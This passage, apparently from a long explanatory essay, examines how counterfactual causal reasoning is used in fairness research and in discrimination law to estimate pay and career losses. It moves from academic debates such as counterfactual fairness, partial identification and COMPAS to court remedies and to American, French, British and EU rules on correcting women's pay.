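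Neither effect on pay captures all of disparate treatment. A woman can show that sex was a motivating factor in the panel's decision even if the panel would also have rejected her as a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this point against Pearl, who they think treats the direct effect as what Title VII forbids.

Disparate impact involves another kind of counterfactual, in which the court keeps everyone's sex the same and imagines a different rule. If the firm promoted only people who had worked ten years without a break, the women would ask how many of them would have been promoted under a different requirement. Courts consider a worker's whole history mainly when they decide on a remedy, after she has proved a violation.

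### Can sex or race change on its own?

All these calculations assume that we can change a person's sex or race and leave the rest of the person intact. The statistician Paul Holland rejected this assumption in 1986, arguing that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment because a unit whose attribute changes is no longer the same unit.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that researchers can get around the practical difficulty of varying race, for instance by showing a decision-maker identical credentials with different signs of race. The article's objection is about what race is. On the view most academics say they hold, racial categories are the product of slavery, immigration law, segregation and other social practices, and race is more than skin colour or a name. If race affects how people interpret everything else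 about a person, no two people can be identical except for their race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to sex and to Pearl's graphs, which assume modularity, meaning that one arrow can change while the others keep working as before. They compare this with treating "Catholic" as a cause of belief in the Pope's infallibility. If such beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, nobody can remove them all and study the effect of Catholicism on its own.

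They think the same is true of sex, because part of what sex means in our society is that more men than women apply to maths departments. They also imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting someone for that reason would be irrational, but it would not be wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. So they doubt that a calculation about a world where men and women apply to maths at equal rates can show whether today's admissions are discriminatory.

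Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid some of these difficulties by studying the decision-maker's perception of a trait. We can imagine that the pay-setter took a woman for a man without having to imagine her life as a man. Greiner explained in a blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, that the natural starting point is the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Anything settled before then stays fixed.

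This rule about timing can produce either figure in the pay example, depending on whose conduct the analyst decides is at issue. If the decision-maker is a manager who first meets the woman at this year's pay review, her rank is already settled and the adjustment is 3. If the decision-maker is the firm, which has known her sex since it hired her, her rank came later and the adjustment is 13. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say Greiner and Rubin's approach is now the predominant one in causal inference, but they question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment.

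Kusner and colleagues regard a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They consider it counterproductive to say that race and sex cannot be causes. One of them, Ricardo Silva, later called the argument from the complexity of race a "zombie". He quoted a jibe that many statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the company behind the SAT, which would benefit if neither could affect anyone's score. The jibe does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who are trying to explain why discrimination is wrong, though it may be a good reason for suspicion.

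Their objection matters most for the adjustment of 13, which requires a story about the career she would have had as a man. It matters much less for the 3, because that number is in the employer's own formula and can be deleted without a theory of what sex is. But few employers write their bias down as a number. If a pay-setter reads a career break as a lack of commitment in a woman and as bad luck in a man, a regression that holds career breaks fixed will miss some of the discrimination. The critics propose instead to work out what a category means in society and then decide which uses of it are unfair. This may explain better why a decision was wrong, but it does not produce a sum of money.

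### Many models fit the same pay data

Even people who accept these counterfactuals may be unable to calculate them. A quantity is identified if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Individual counterfactuals are usually not identified, because nobody observes the same person as both a man and a woman.

Of the ten people with the same record, the women earn 50, 53, 54, 57 and 61, and the men earn 54, 58, 60, 62 and 66. Even if we make the generous assumption that the five men's pay is exactly what the five women would have earned as men, we still do not know which woman matches which man.

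| Woman's pay | If she would hold the same place among the men | If the order would be reversed | If her place among women reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54 (+4) | 66 (+16) | 60 on average (+10) |
| 54 | 60 (+6) | 60 (+6) | 60 on average (+6) |
| 61 | 66 (+5) | 54 (−7) | 60 on average (−1) |

The women's average gain is 5 in every column, and the data fit all three equally well. A full reversal is hard to believe, but the salary data don't rule it out. An experiment would not help, because it would show how pay is distributed for men and for women but not how the salary a person would get as a man is linked to the salary the same person would get as a woman.

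The choice of column also affects who gets a raise. An employer that lifts every woman to the predicted 60 is relying on the last column, in which we learn nothing about a woman from her low pay except that she is a woman. An employer that believes the ranking by talent mostly stays the same would give each woman a raise of about 5, including the one who already earns 61. Kusner and colleagues say that such assumptions generally can't be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable, and should be treated as provisional conjectures.

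### Counterfactual fairness and equal group rates

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is practically equivalent to demographic parity, a much simpler test that requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. They reason that a counterfactually fair prediction is based on background factors unrelated to the trait, so its distribution must be the same in every group. Conversely, they take any prediction that satisfies parity and define the hidden background factor as the prediction itself. In that causal model, changing the trait does not change the prediction, so the prediction is counterfactually fair.

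Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that the second argument relies on mistaking a mathematical construction for a real cause. Suppose the employer in the ten-salary example awards bonuses by each person's rank among colleagues of the same sex. Men and women then receive the same spread of bonuses, so the scheme satisfies parity. But if the women's order would be reversed had they been men, the woman on 50 gets the smallest bonus and would have got the largest as a man. Silva's own counterexample uses bell-shaped distributions and scores each person by the number of standard deviations from the group's average. He shows that whether this score is counterfactually fair depends on a correlation that no data can reveal.

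Silva has the stronger argument. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they are free to build a causal model of their choice. Their proof shows that the bonuses are fair in some imaginable world, but a woman who complains about her bonus wants to know whether it is fair in the actual one. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest setting, but not in general. Path-specific fairness doesn't guarantee parity, since Berkeley could satisfy it while admitting 44% of men and 35% of women.

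Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, take a middle position. They assume that an analyst can recover each person's underlying ability from the data, and that other influences, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, are drawn again in the counterfactual world. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among people of equal ability. Their method finds a person's rank among members of their own group with the same ability, then averages what people at that rank and ability receive in each group, weighted by group size.

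If all ten people in the salary example are equally able, this method would set the salaries of the middle woman and the middle man (54 and 60) to 57 each. Both sexes would average the sex-blind 57.5, but the men would take a pay cut, which the Equal Pay Act prohibits. The method also needs a lot of data. Its unfairness and extra prediction error shrink roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving them takes about eight times as many people.

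### Bounds instead of a single answer

If the data fit many models, an analyst can report the range of answers those models allow, an approach called partial identification. Suppose that nobody has seen the scores or the panel's standards at the firm with 100 men and 100 women, and we know only that 40% of men and 25% of women are at rank 2. If men and women have the same mix of background factors, 40 of the women would have reached rank 2 as men. At least 15 of those 40 must now be at rank 1, because only 25 women are at rank 2, and it is possible that all 40 are at rank 1.

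Between 15 and 40 of the 75 women at rank 1 (20% to 53%) would therefore have been promoted if they had been men. Their average pay as men would be between 62 and 65.3, so the average adjustment is between 5 and 8.3. If we also assume that no woman would have done worse as a man, the average adjustment is exactly 5. But each woman's own shortfall is either 3 or 13, so giving all 75 the average adjustment would pay every one of them the wrong amount.

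Real cases have more variables, so the ranges are harder to compute. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that first infers which causal graphs fit the data. It then draws thousands of models consistent with those graphs and the data, and reports the interval that contains 95% of the answers. On 50,000 simulated cases, the intervals contained the true answers, which were known.

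They then studied COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The share of defendants with a high risk score was 25 percentage points larger among African Americans than among others. The method attributed this gap to a "spurious" effect of 23 to 28 points. Such an effect comes from causes that race and the score share, such as where people live, and not from race affecting the score. The graph had no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS passed Kusner and colleagues' test for race. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect should still count as unfair, because it concerns an algorithm's output and nobody knows all the factors behind it.

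That result depends on the inferred graph, and on data that reduced a criminal record to whether someone had more than two prior offences. The intervals for other traits were much wider. The effect of sex through criminal records and charges could be anywhere from a 6-point decrease to a 17-point increase in the chance of a high score. An employer with an interval like that for promotions could not tell whether being women had reduced its female employees' chances.

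## Putting people where they would have been: remedies and duties the law imposes

Courts often have to put a figure on a worker's loss using uncertain evidence. Once she has proved discrimination, a judge can't award her nothing just because nobody can observe the career she would otherwise have had. American courts manage the uncertainty mainly through rules about who must prove what. Other laws require an employer to adjust someone's pay without any proof of discrimination, and specify the method of calculation in advance.

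### Back pay

Courts applying Title VII usually aim for make-whole relief, which puts a victim of discrimination where he or she would have been without it. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), about a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. Until 1964 the mill reserved its skilled, better-paid lines of work for white employees. In 1968 it added the formerly Black lines to the bottom of the white ones, but promotions and layoffs still depended largely on seniority within each job, and only white workers had seniority in the better jobs.

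The trial judge ordered the company to count seniority across the whole plant but refused to award back pay, the wages workers lose through discrimination. The judge's reasons were that the company had not acted in bad faith and that the workers had first said they did not want back pay, then asked for it nearly five years after they sued.

Justice Potter Stewart rejected the first reason. A worker loses the same wages whether or not the employer meant harm, and requiring bad faith would turn compensation into punishment. He took his standard from an 1867 decision, under which the injured person should be "placed, as near as may be, in the situation he would have occupied" without the wrong. A judge may refuse back pay only for reasons that, if courts applied them generally, would not defeat Title VII's purposes of ending discrimination and compensating its victims. Stewart left the lower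 courts to decide whether the late request had harmed the company enough to justify refusing back pay.

Congress set the main terms of the calculation. The court works out what the worker would have earned and subtracts what she did earn, or could have earned with reasonable diligence. It can go back no more than two years before she filed her charge. If an employer underpaid a woman by $6,000 a year because of her sex for five years before she filed and for the two years the case took, she recovers four years' losses, or $24,000, but not the $18,000 from the first three years. If an employer unlawfully refused her a job paying $50,000 and she took one paying $38,000, she recovers $12,000 a year. If she could easily have found one paying $42,000, she recovers $8,000 a year.

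### Seniority and the workers who lose by it

Back pay does not restore a worker's place in the queue for future benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Franks v. Bowman Transportation Co.* (1976). Bowman, a trucking company, had refused to hire Black applicants as long-distance drivers. One of them, Lee, received $13,124.58 in back pay for the eight months between his rejection and his hiring. The lower courts ordered Bowman to give the other applicants priority for new vacancies but would not backdate anyone's seniority to the date of application.

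Seniority at Bowman determined the order of layoffs, the length of holidays, the size of pensions and who had first choice of routes. The choice of routes affected earnings because the company paid drivers by the mile. Suppose the company rejected a Black applicant in 1968, hired him in 1973 and took on 50 other drivers in between. If he starts at the bottom and the company then lays off 20 people, he is laid off first. If his seniority dates from 1968, he stays, and a driver who joined after 1968 is laid off instead.

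That driver may have done nothing wrong. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, accepted this, but pointed out that such a conflict arises whenever employers distribute scarce benefits by seniority. If that were enough to deny the remedy, hardly any victim would get it. He held that victims should ordinarily receive seniority from the date they applied. He added that they would still share the burden of the past discrimination, because white drivers who had won jobs when Bowman turned Black applicants away kept their seniority. The victims therefore ranked below more people than they would have if the company had hired fairly.

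Chief Justice Warren Burger, who dissented on this point, would usually have given victims money instead, so that the company bore the cost of its own wrong. His objection is fair, but it applies only to benefits that workers compete for. Backdating someone's pension rights takes nothing from their colleagues.

### Who would have had the job

A court also has to decide who the victims were. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government proved that a national trucking company had kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its line-driving (long-distance) jobs, but it gave specific evidence about only some 40 people. The appeals court had nevertheless offered all the minority employees in the case seniority in those jobs, backdated to when each became qualified.

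Stewart, again writing for the Court, described a trial in two stages. In the first, the government must prove that discrimination was the company's regular practice. In the second, the court holds hearings about individuals. Anyone who applied for a line-driving job and did not get it counts as a victim unless the company proves that it had a lawful reason, such as having no vacancy or a better candidate who would have gotten the job. Stewart thought it fair to put this burden on the company because it had already lost the first stage, it held the records, and any one of its refusals was now more likely to have been discriminatory.

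Many employees had never applied, but Stewart refused to exclude them automatically. He reasoned that if an employer hangs a "Whites Only" sign on its hiring office door, its victims include people who read the sign and walked away. But each nonapplicant must prove that he would have applied if the company had not discriminated. The evidence might be an informal inquiry, or even his testimony that he wanted the job but told no one, if the judge believes it.

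The government argued that anyone who now accepted a line-driving job had shown that he had wanted one all along. Stewart disagreed because the court was offering the job with years of backdated seniority, whereas a driver who transferred in the ordinary way started at the bottom, with the worst routes and the highest risk of layoff. Line driving was also not obviously better than city driving. It usually paid more, but city drivers had regular hours and slept at home, and at two California terminals in 1971 they earned substantially more than line drivers. Many white city drivers had stayed in their jobs even though nobody had kept them out of line driving.

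Stewart admitted that recreating the past would involve "a degree of approximation and imprecision". There might be several victims for each vacancy and the trial judge would have to weigh their claims against each other and then against those of drivers waiting to return from layoff.

Courts also limit how far back they recreate the past. People who suffered discrimination only before Title VII took effect received nothing, and nobody could receive seniority from an earlier date. The court therefore imagines a company that obeyed the law from July 1965, rather than a country in which nobody had ever discriminated.

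### Dividing a loss by formula

Individual hearings sometimes fail because an employer kept poor records, promoted people by no clear standard or discriminated for decades. In *Pettway v. American Cast Iron Pipe Co.* (1974), a federal appeals court feared that such hearings would get bogged down in hypothetical judgments. It allowed the trial court to estimate the loss of the whole class, for instance by comparing Black workers' pay with the pay of workers of similar ability and length of service who had not faced discrimination. Doubts about the figures would count against the employer. This estimate resembles the predicted salary in the earlier example, but the court uses it only after someone has proved discrimination.

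Courts also divide a loss when they know how many jobs discrimination took from a group but not which members would have gotten them. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), eight white firefighters in Washington, D.C., showed that race had influenced two promotions for which the city had passed them over. The trial judge awarded each of the eight the full value of a promotion. The appeals court reversed the award because only two of them could have been promoted, and told the judge to divide the value of two promotions according to each man's chance of getting one.

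The employer that hired 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women filled 102 jobs. If it had hired without regard to sex, it would have hired about 51 women, nine more than it did. If each job was worth $10,000 more than the rejected women earned elsewhere, the group lost $90,000, and dividing that equally gives each of the 58 rejected women about $1,552. Nine of them probably lost $10,000 and the other 49 lost nothing, so the payments add up to the right total but are too low for nine women and too high for the rest.

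Here too, the award depends on the baseline. If the court assumed that women would have been hired at the men's rate of 60%, the shortfall would be 18 jobs and the award would double. But the employer would then have needed 120 jobs, and it had only 102.

The Supreme Court limited these methods in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), a suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women. An appeals court had suggested holding hearings for a random sample of them and applying the results to the rest. If 60% of the sample had good claims averaging $5,000, for instance, Wal-Mart would owe 0.6 × 1.5 million × $5,000, or $4.5 billion. Justice Antonin Scalia called this "Trial by Formula" and rejected it, because Title VII entitled Wal-Mart to show that it had lawful reasons for how it treated any particular woman.

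*Dougherty* and *Wal-Mart* are compatible because the court in *Dougherty* knew that the city had made two tainted promotions and used a formula only to divide their value, while in *Wal-Mart* the formula would have had to establish how many women had lost anything. Judges continued to use formulas like the one in *Dougherty*. In 2012 a federal judge estimated that New York City's firefighter exams, which had an unlawful disparate impact, had cost Black and Hispanic applicants up to about $128 million in wages, before subtracting what they had earned in other jobs. The city later settled for about $98 million.

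### Service members and the escalator

An American employer may owe a counterfactual salary even if it has never discriminated against anyone. Under the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act of 1994, an employee who returns from military service is generally entitled to the job she would have had if she had stayed. The regulation *What position is the employee entitled to upon reemployment* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, calls this the escalator position. It may be higher or lower than the one she left. If the employer would have demoted her or laid her off while she was away, she returns to the lower job or to layoff status.

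She has to show with "reasonable certainty" what she would have received, which according to the Code of Federal Regulations means a high probability, not absolute certainty. She can do this by showing that colleagues with similar seniority received the benefit. The employer cannot rebut her claim with a chain of unlikely events that might have kept her from receiving it.

To decide whether she would have earned a merit raise, the employer may look at her own work, her past raises, and the pay history of people in similar jobs. If she regularly earned merit raises before she left, her new salary should include the raise she missed. If the raise depended on an exam, the employer should give her time to settle back in before she takes it.

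Suppose she earned $50,000 when she left for two years. Everyone received a 3% raise in the first year, which would have taken her to $51,500. In the second year everyone received another 3%, and most people with her record also received 2% for merit. Her salary on return is $51,500 × 1.05 = $54,075. If the company also cut all salaries by 4% just before she came back, her salary on return is $51,912.

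Promotions are harder to predict because managers usually have some choice. In *Rivera-Meléndez v. Pfizer Pharmaceuticals* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the reasonable-certainty test applies to them too. A returning reservist can therefore claim a promotion his manager had no obligation to give, if he can show it was highly probable that he would have received it.

### The French rule on maternity leave

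France uses a much simpler baseline for women who return from maternity leave. The government's 2005 equal pay bill, in the records of the Assemblée nationale, described the leave as a breaking point in women's careers, including their raises. Women on leave already received general raises, so the bill dealt with the individual raises that managers give at their discretion.

Since 2006, a mother in France returning from maternity leave has been entitled to all the general raises given while she was away, plus the average of the individual raises that employees in her professional category received. If that comparison is impossible, the employer uses the average for the whole company. A collective agreement can replace this rule, but only with terms at least as favourable (French Business Law, *Article L1225-26 of the French Labour Code*, which reprints the provision). In 2018 France's highest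 civil court held that the rule is mandatory, so an employer cannot substitute a one-off bonus even if the woman agrees to it (myRHline, a human resources site, *Retour de congé maternité*).

The average raise can be calculated among the people who received one or among everyone. Ucanss' *Note technique portant sur les garanties en matière salariale* (2007), guidance from the employers' federation for French social security bodies, tells employers to divide the total raises by everyone in the category, including those who got nothing. Suppose a category has 20 employees and eight of them receive raises of €50 a month. The returning mother gets €400 ÷ 20 = €20 a month. If she had stayed, she might have received €50 or nothing.

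Unlike the American method for service members, the French one does not use a woman's own record. It therefore undercompensates women who usually get raises and overcompensates those who usually don't, but the employer needs only two numbers, and nobody has to argue about how good she was at her job. To limit overpayment, Ucanss does not let the catch-up raise take her above the maximum for her grade, which she could not have passed had she been working.

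Because the rule depends on dates, it can exclude a woman who was on leave for half the year under review. Ucanss' *Rappel des règles de calcul de la garantie salariale* (2021) gives the example of a woman on leave from April to October whose employer announces raises in December, backdated to January. Neither date falls within her leave, so the 2007 guidance did not entitle her to a catch-up. Ucanss added a year-end guarantee for such cases, partly because French employers score up to 15 points on a public equality index for giving raises to women who return from maternity leave.

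The rule depends on the type of leave, not only on the parent's sex. The 2007 guidance also covered fathers who took adoption leave or took over the leave after the mother's death. It excluded unpaid parental leave, which either parent can take. Boris Vallaud, a member of the French parliament, complained in a written question, *Congé parental d'éducation*, that people returning from that leave, especially women, still face stagnant pay and slower careers.

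### Direct and indirect discrimination in Britain and the European Union

British law has counterparts to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Under section 19, indirect discrimination means applying a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless applying it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that EU law is broadly the same.

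Sargeant and Magnusson stress that intention is irrelevant to direct discrimination in Britain. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61. The state pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so she swam free and he paid 75p. The council wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found direct discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman. Sargeant and Magnusson treat the pension age as an exact proxy for sex. The contrast with America is smaller than they suggest, since the pension fund in *Manhart* also lost although it bore no ill will. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result to *Manhart* in a 2011 case, after which insurers could no longer vary premiums by sex.

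Claimants alleging indirect discrimination initially have less to prove in Britain than in America. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants failed a promotion test more often than others, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference, though the employer could still try to justify the test.

### The imagined comparator

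The test in section 13 is whether the employer treated the claimant less favourably than it "treats or would treat others". The words "would treat" allow a claimant to use a hypothetical comparator. For example, a woman whose firm has never employed a man in her job can ask the tribunal to decide how the firm would have treated one.

The imagined person must be in the same relevant circumstances as the claimant, and this requirement can defeat a claim. In *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), a female chief inspector in Northern Ireland lost the task of appraising junior officers after some of them complained about her. Two male chief inspectors kept the task, but nobody had complained about them. The House of Lords held that the valid comparator was instead an imagined male chief inspector facing similar complaints, and she had no evidence that her superiors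 would have let him carry on. Lord Nicholls suggested that tribunals could often avoid such puzzles by first asking why the employer acted as it did.

Equal pay claims are stricter because, in Britain and under the American Equal Pay Act, a woman must normally compare her pay with that of an actual man who does equal work. If there is none, she can bring an ordinary direct discrimination claim over her pay, but she has to show that her employer paid her less because she was a woman.

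### Positive action

British and European law allow employers to favour a disadvantaged group only within limits, a practice called positive action. Section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer choose a candidate from an underrepresented group if the candidates are equally qualified, the choice is proportionate, and the employer has no general policy of favouring that group.

The EU's court accepted a preference of this kind in *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). Where women held fewer of the senior posts, the German state promoted a woman over an equally qualified man unless reasons specific to him favored promoting him instead. Hellmut Marschall, a teacher, lost a promotion under the rule. The court accepted the rule because it allowed exceptions for individual men, unlike a Bremen rule the court had rejected two years earlier, which gave women automatic priority.

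In Britain, Cheshire Police went too far by treating all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified and then giving priority to those from underrepresented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had done very well in the interview, did not get a job. An employment tribunal ruled for him in 2019 because passing the interview did not make all the candidates equally qualified.

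In *Griesmar* (2001), the EU's court considered a French rule that credited female civil servants with an extra year of pension service for each child. Joseph Griesmar, a father of three, asked for the same credit. The court held that the credit compensated for the career costs of bringing up children, so fathers who had brought up their children had to receive it too. It also held that the credit was not valid positive action, because an addition at retirement did nothing about the obstacles women had met during their careers. The decision does not rule out paying a woman for a proven loss, but it weighs against an employer using sex as a shortcut for identifying who has suffered one.

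### The Pay Transparency Directive

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 requires employers to look for pay gaps before anyone sues. Employers with at least 100 workers have to report pay by sex for each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value, with the smaller ones phased in later. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three conditions are met:

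- Average pay for men and women in some category differs by at least 5%.
- The employer cannot justify the difference with objective, gender-neutral criteria.
- The employer has not corrected it within six months of reporting it.

Suppose men in a category earn €3,200 a month on average and women €3,000. The gap is 200 ÷ 3,200 = 6.25%. Raising the women's average to a little over €3,040 would bring it below 5%, but a woman whom the employer had underpaid because of her sex would still have a separate right to uncapped compensation that puts her where she would have been without the discrimination. If she has no real comparator, she can use other evidence, including statistics and how the employer would have treated someone else.

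The 5% trigger is therefore a warning about a group and does not measure what the employer owes any individual. Responding with an equal raise for every woman in the category would face the same objections as the women-only raise.

Few countries met the deadline of 7 June 2026 for writing the Directive into national law. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported in September that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so in full. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had done so in part, and 13 countries were working on bills. Spain followed with a decree that took effect on 19 November. The law firm Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026) described Spain as days away from finishing the process. The Directive does not bind Britain, which has left the EU.

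### A loss, a baseline and a person

These rules come from different countries and apply to different events, but each specifies what someone lost, how to measure it, and who receives the money or the job.

| Rule | Loss | Baseline | Person entitled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII back pay and seniority | Wages or rank lost through proven discrimination | Her career without the unlawful act | A victim, unless the employer proves that she was not one |
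| Class back pay by formula | Jobs or wages that a group lost through proven discrimination | The group's share under a fair process, or the pay of similar workers | Members of the group, in shares |
| American service members | Raises and promotions missed during service | What she would have received with reasonable certainty | The returning employee |
| French maternity rule | Individual raises missed during leave | The average raise in her category | The returning employee |
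| EU Pay Transparency Directive, individual claims | Pay lost through sex discrimination | Her position without the discrimination | The worker who suffered it |

The law tolerates considerable error in the amount. The French average is wrong for nearly everyone who receives it, and some class back pay may go to people who lost nothing. But in each case something other than sex or race connects the person to the loss, such as a refused application, a period of service, or a missed pay round. An employer that raises all its women to a predicted salary without any finding of discrimination has a baseline, but it has not shown which women suffered a loss.

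## Raising one group's pay to a predicted level

Several American universities have done roughly what the employer in the example did. They used a formula to estimate what each woman would have earned as a man, raised the pay of women who earned less than that, and gave no raise to equally low-paid men. Men sued, and five federal appeals court decisions from 1975 to 2002 are still the main guide to whether such raises are lawful. The first two concern the Equal Pay Act and the others mainly Title VII.

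### The Equal Pay Act

A claimant under the Equal Pay Act has to show unequal pay for equal work, but not that anyone intended to discriminate. In *Freyd v. University of Oregon* (2021), Judge Bybee explained that courts compare the jobs, not the people who hold them. An employer that thinks one employee does the job better has to make that argument later, as a defence.

An employer defeats an Equal Pay Act claim if it proves one of the Act's four exceptions, such as a seniority system or a factor other than sex. Suppose a woman earns $54,000 and a man in the same job earns $60,000. If the firm pays everyone $1,000 extra for each year of service and he has served six years longer, she loses. If the employer can't explain the $6,000 difference, she can usually recover it for the two years before she sued, plus an equal amount as liquidated damages.

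The Act forbids an employer to comply by lowering anyone's wages, so raising one person's pay by mistake can be expensive. Suppose an employer raises one woman's pay from $54,000 to $60,000 without a good reason, while ten men doing equal work earn $54,000. The employer then has to raise the men's pay to $60,000 too, which brings the total cost to $66,000 a year.

### Nebraska's minimum salary for women

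In 1972 the University of Nebraska learned that federal investigators had found unlawful pay discrimination against women at the University of Wisconsin. Nebraska feared losing federal money too, and had its colleges check their salaries. A committee for the agriculture and home economics colleges decided that education, specialisation, experience and merit explained what men earned, and put a price on each. New PhDs started at $14,000, which the committee split into $8,000 for a bachelor's degree, $2,000 for a master's, $3,000 for a doctorate and $1,000 for specialisation. It attributed the rest of the men's pay to experience and merit. For specialist staff this gave

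formula salary = education + specialisation + $106 × (3 × years of direct experience + 1.5 × years of related experience) ÷ merit rating

where 1 is the best merit rating and 5 the worst. A specialist with a doctorate, eight years of direct experience, four years of related experience and a merit rating of 2 had a formula salary of $14,000 + $106 × 30 ÷ 2 = $15,590.

Of the 125 women, 33 (26%) earned less than the formula amount, and the university raised their pay to that amount on 1 July 1972. Of the 272 men, 92 (34%) also earned less, but the university did not raise their pay. The university asked a court to declare the raises lawful, naming its male staff as defendants, and the men counterclaimed.

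In *Board of Regents of the University of Nebraska v. Dawes* (1975), Judge Heaney ruled for men who earned less than the minimum salary the university had set by formula for women with much the same education, experience and merit. The university argued that other factors might matter too, but Heaney would not let it add factors after men complained, since it had chosen the original ones itself. The trial judge had sided with the university because the average man earned $1,337 above the formula and the average woman only $744 above it. Heaney doubted those figures and thought them largely irrelevant, because a claimant has to show only that the employer discriminated against some members of one sex, not all of them.

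### Northern Illinois and a fixed sum

Northern Illinois University had better evidence that it had underpaid women. In December 1974 a federal civil rights office told the university that it had reasonable cause to believe women there faced discrimination in pay and promotion, and threatened its federal contracts. Using its own regression, the university estimated that women's pay fell short by a total of about $150,000 a year. It added that sum to its normal salary budget and divided the sum among female faculty by points. A woman gained points for long service, for earning less than the average man of her rank, and for having spent longer in that rank than he had. She lost points if she earned more than he did or had spent less time in the rank. Each point was worth 60 cents a month.

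More than 100 men joined a suit arguing that the university should have applied the formula to them too. Judge Fairchild (1985), in *Ende v. Board of Regents of Regency Universities*, rejected the claim. He reasoned that the formula distributed the money needed to undo discrimination rather than setting a rate for a job, and that giving men the same raises would have increased everyone's pay and kept the gap. He held that a raise restoring a victim of discrimination to the salary she would otherwise have had counts as a factor other than sex, even though she had earned less because of her sex. Otherwise, an employer could violate the Equal Pay Act by correcting its own violation of it.

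The lead plaintiff's case shows how heavily this reasoning relied on group evidence. Russell Ende and Inez Bishop were both full professors of elementary education with four years in that rank. Before the raises, he earned $2,025 a month and she earned $1,975. Her raise of $265 brought her to $2,240 and was more than five times the $50 gap between their salaries. The raise might still have been right, since the university might have promoted her late or given her smaller merit raises than a man would have had, but nobody had examined her record. Fairchild gave the university the benefit of the doubt, partly because the men had not challenged its statistics. He did not decide what a court should do if someone proved that the formula had overpaid a particular woman, which he called "misfiring".

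*Dawes* and *Ende* differ mainly in what each university could prove. In Illinois nobody disputed the past discrimination. The statistician Donna Brogan testified that sex predicted pay before the raises but not afterwards. In Nebraska a former dean said the committee had found discrimination, but the committee's chairman said there had been none. Nebraska also had no estimate of a total loss that would limit its raises. Fairchild's distinction between a formula that sets salaries and one that distributes raises is less convincing. Ende claimed the $240 a month that the Illinois formula would have given him, so the university could evidently have applied that formula to men.

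### What the regression leaves out

The men in Illinois lost partly because they accepted the regression, but later plaintiffs challenged it. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service had used regressions to show that they earned less than comparable white colleagues. A lower court rejected the regressions because they left out some measurable factors, but the Supreme Court held that a regression covering the major factors can still prove discrimination. It said omissions normally weaken a regression as evidence but don't make it inadmissible, though some regressions might be too incomplete to be relevant.

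*Bazemore* helps employees who sue over low pay, but an employer that wants to justify a women-only raise is in a harder position, because its own regression may be the only evidence that the raise was needed. Virginia Commonwealth University had always set raises by reviewing each professor's teaching, publications, research and service. When it studied pay by sex, it left these factors out because it considered them too hard to quantify, and controlled for doctorate, rank, tenure and years of experience. The study found that women earned $1,354 less than comparable men in 1989 and $1,982 less in 1991. The university then set aside more than $440,000 for women's raises. Of the 201 women eligible to apply, 172 did, and all of them got raises.

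In *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (1996), five male professors sued under Title VII. Judge Chapman wrote that giving a raise only to women violates Title VII on its face. The university therefore needed the defence that *Weber* and *Johnson* allow for plans correcting a manifest imbalance, a defence now in some doubt. Its only evidence of an imbalance was a study that omitted factors the university used to set pay. The Fourth Circuit voted nine to five to overturn the trial judge's ruling for the university, because the men had raised a real dispute about whether the imbalance existed.

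The study had also ignored the fact that former administrators kept their higher salaries when they returned to teaching. Of the 82 former administrators, 71 were men. That is 12.2% of the 583 men in the study, compared with 5.9% of the 187 women. If each former administrator earned $10,000 extra, this alone would widen the average gap by about $630, nearly a third of the $1,982. It would take a premium of about $31,000 to explain the whole gap. (These are rough figures, since the other variables in the regression may already capture part of the premium.)

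The judges also argued about whether the university could assume that men and women perform equally well on average. Judge Michael Luttig objected that this assumes what the study was supposed to find out. He added that the women might have been outperforming the men, in which case the study understated the discrimination. Judge Blane Michael, in dissent, replied that the men's expert had run no regression of his own to show that performance mattered. Luttig was right about the logic, but adding performance ratings might not settle the matter, because department chairs who underpay women may also underrate them.

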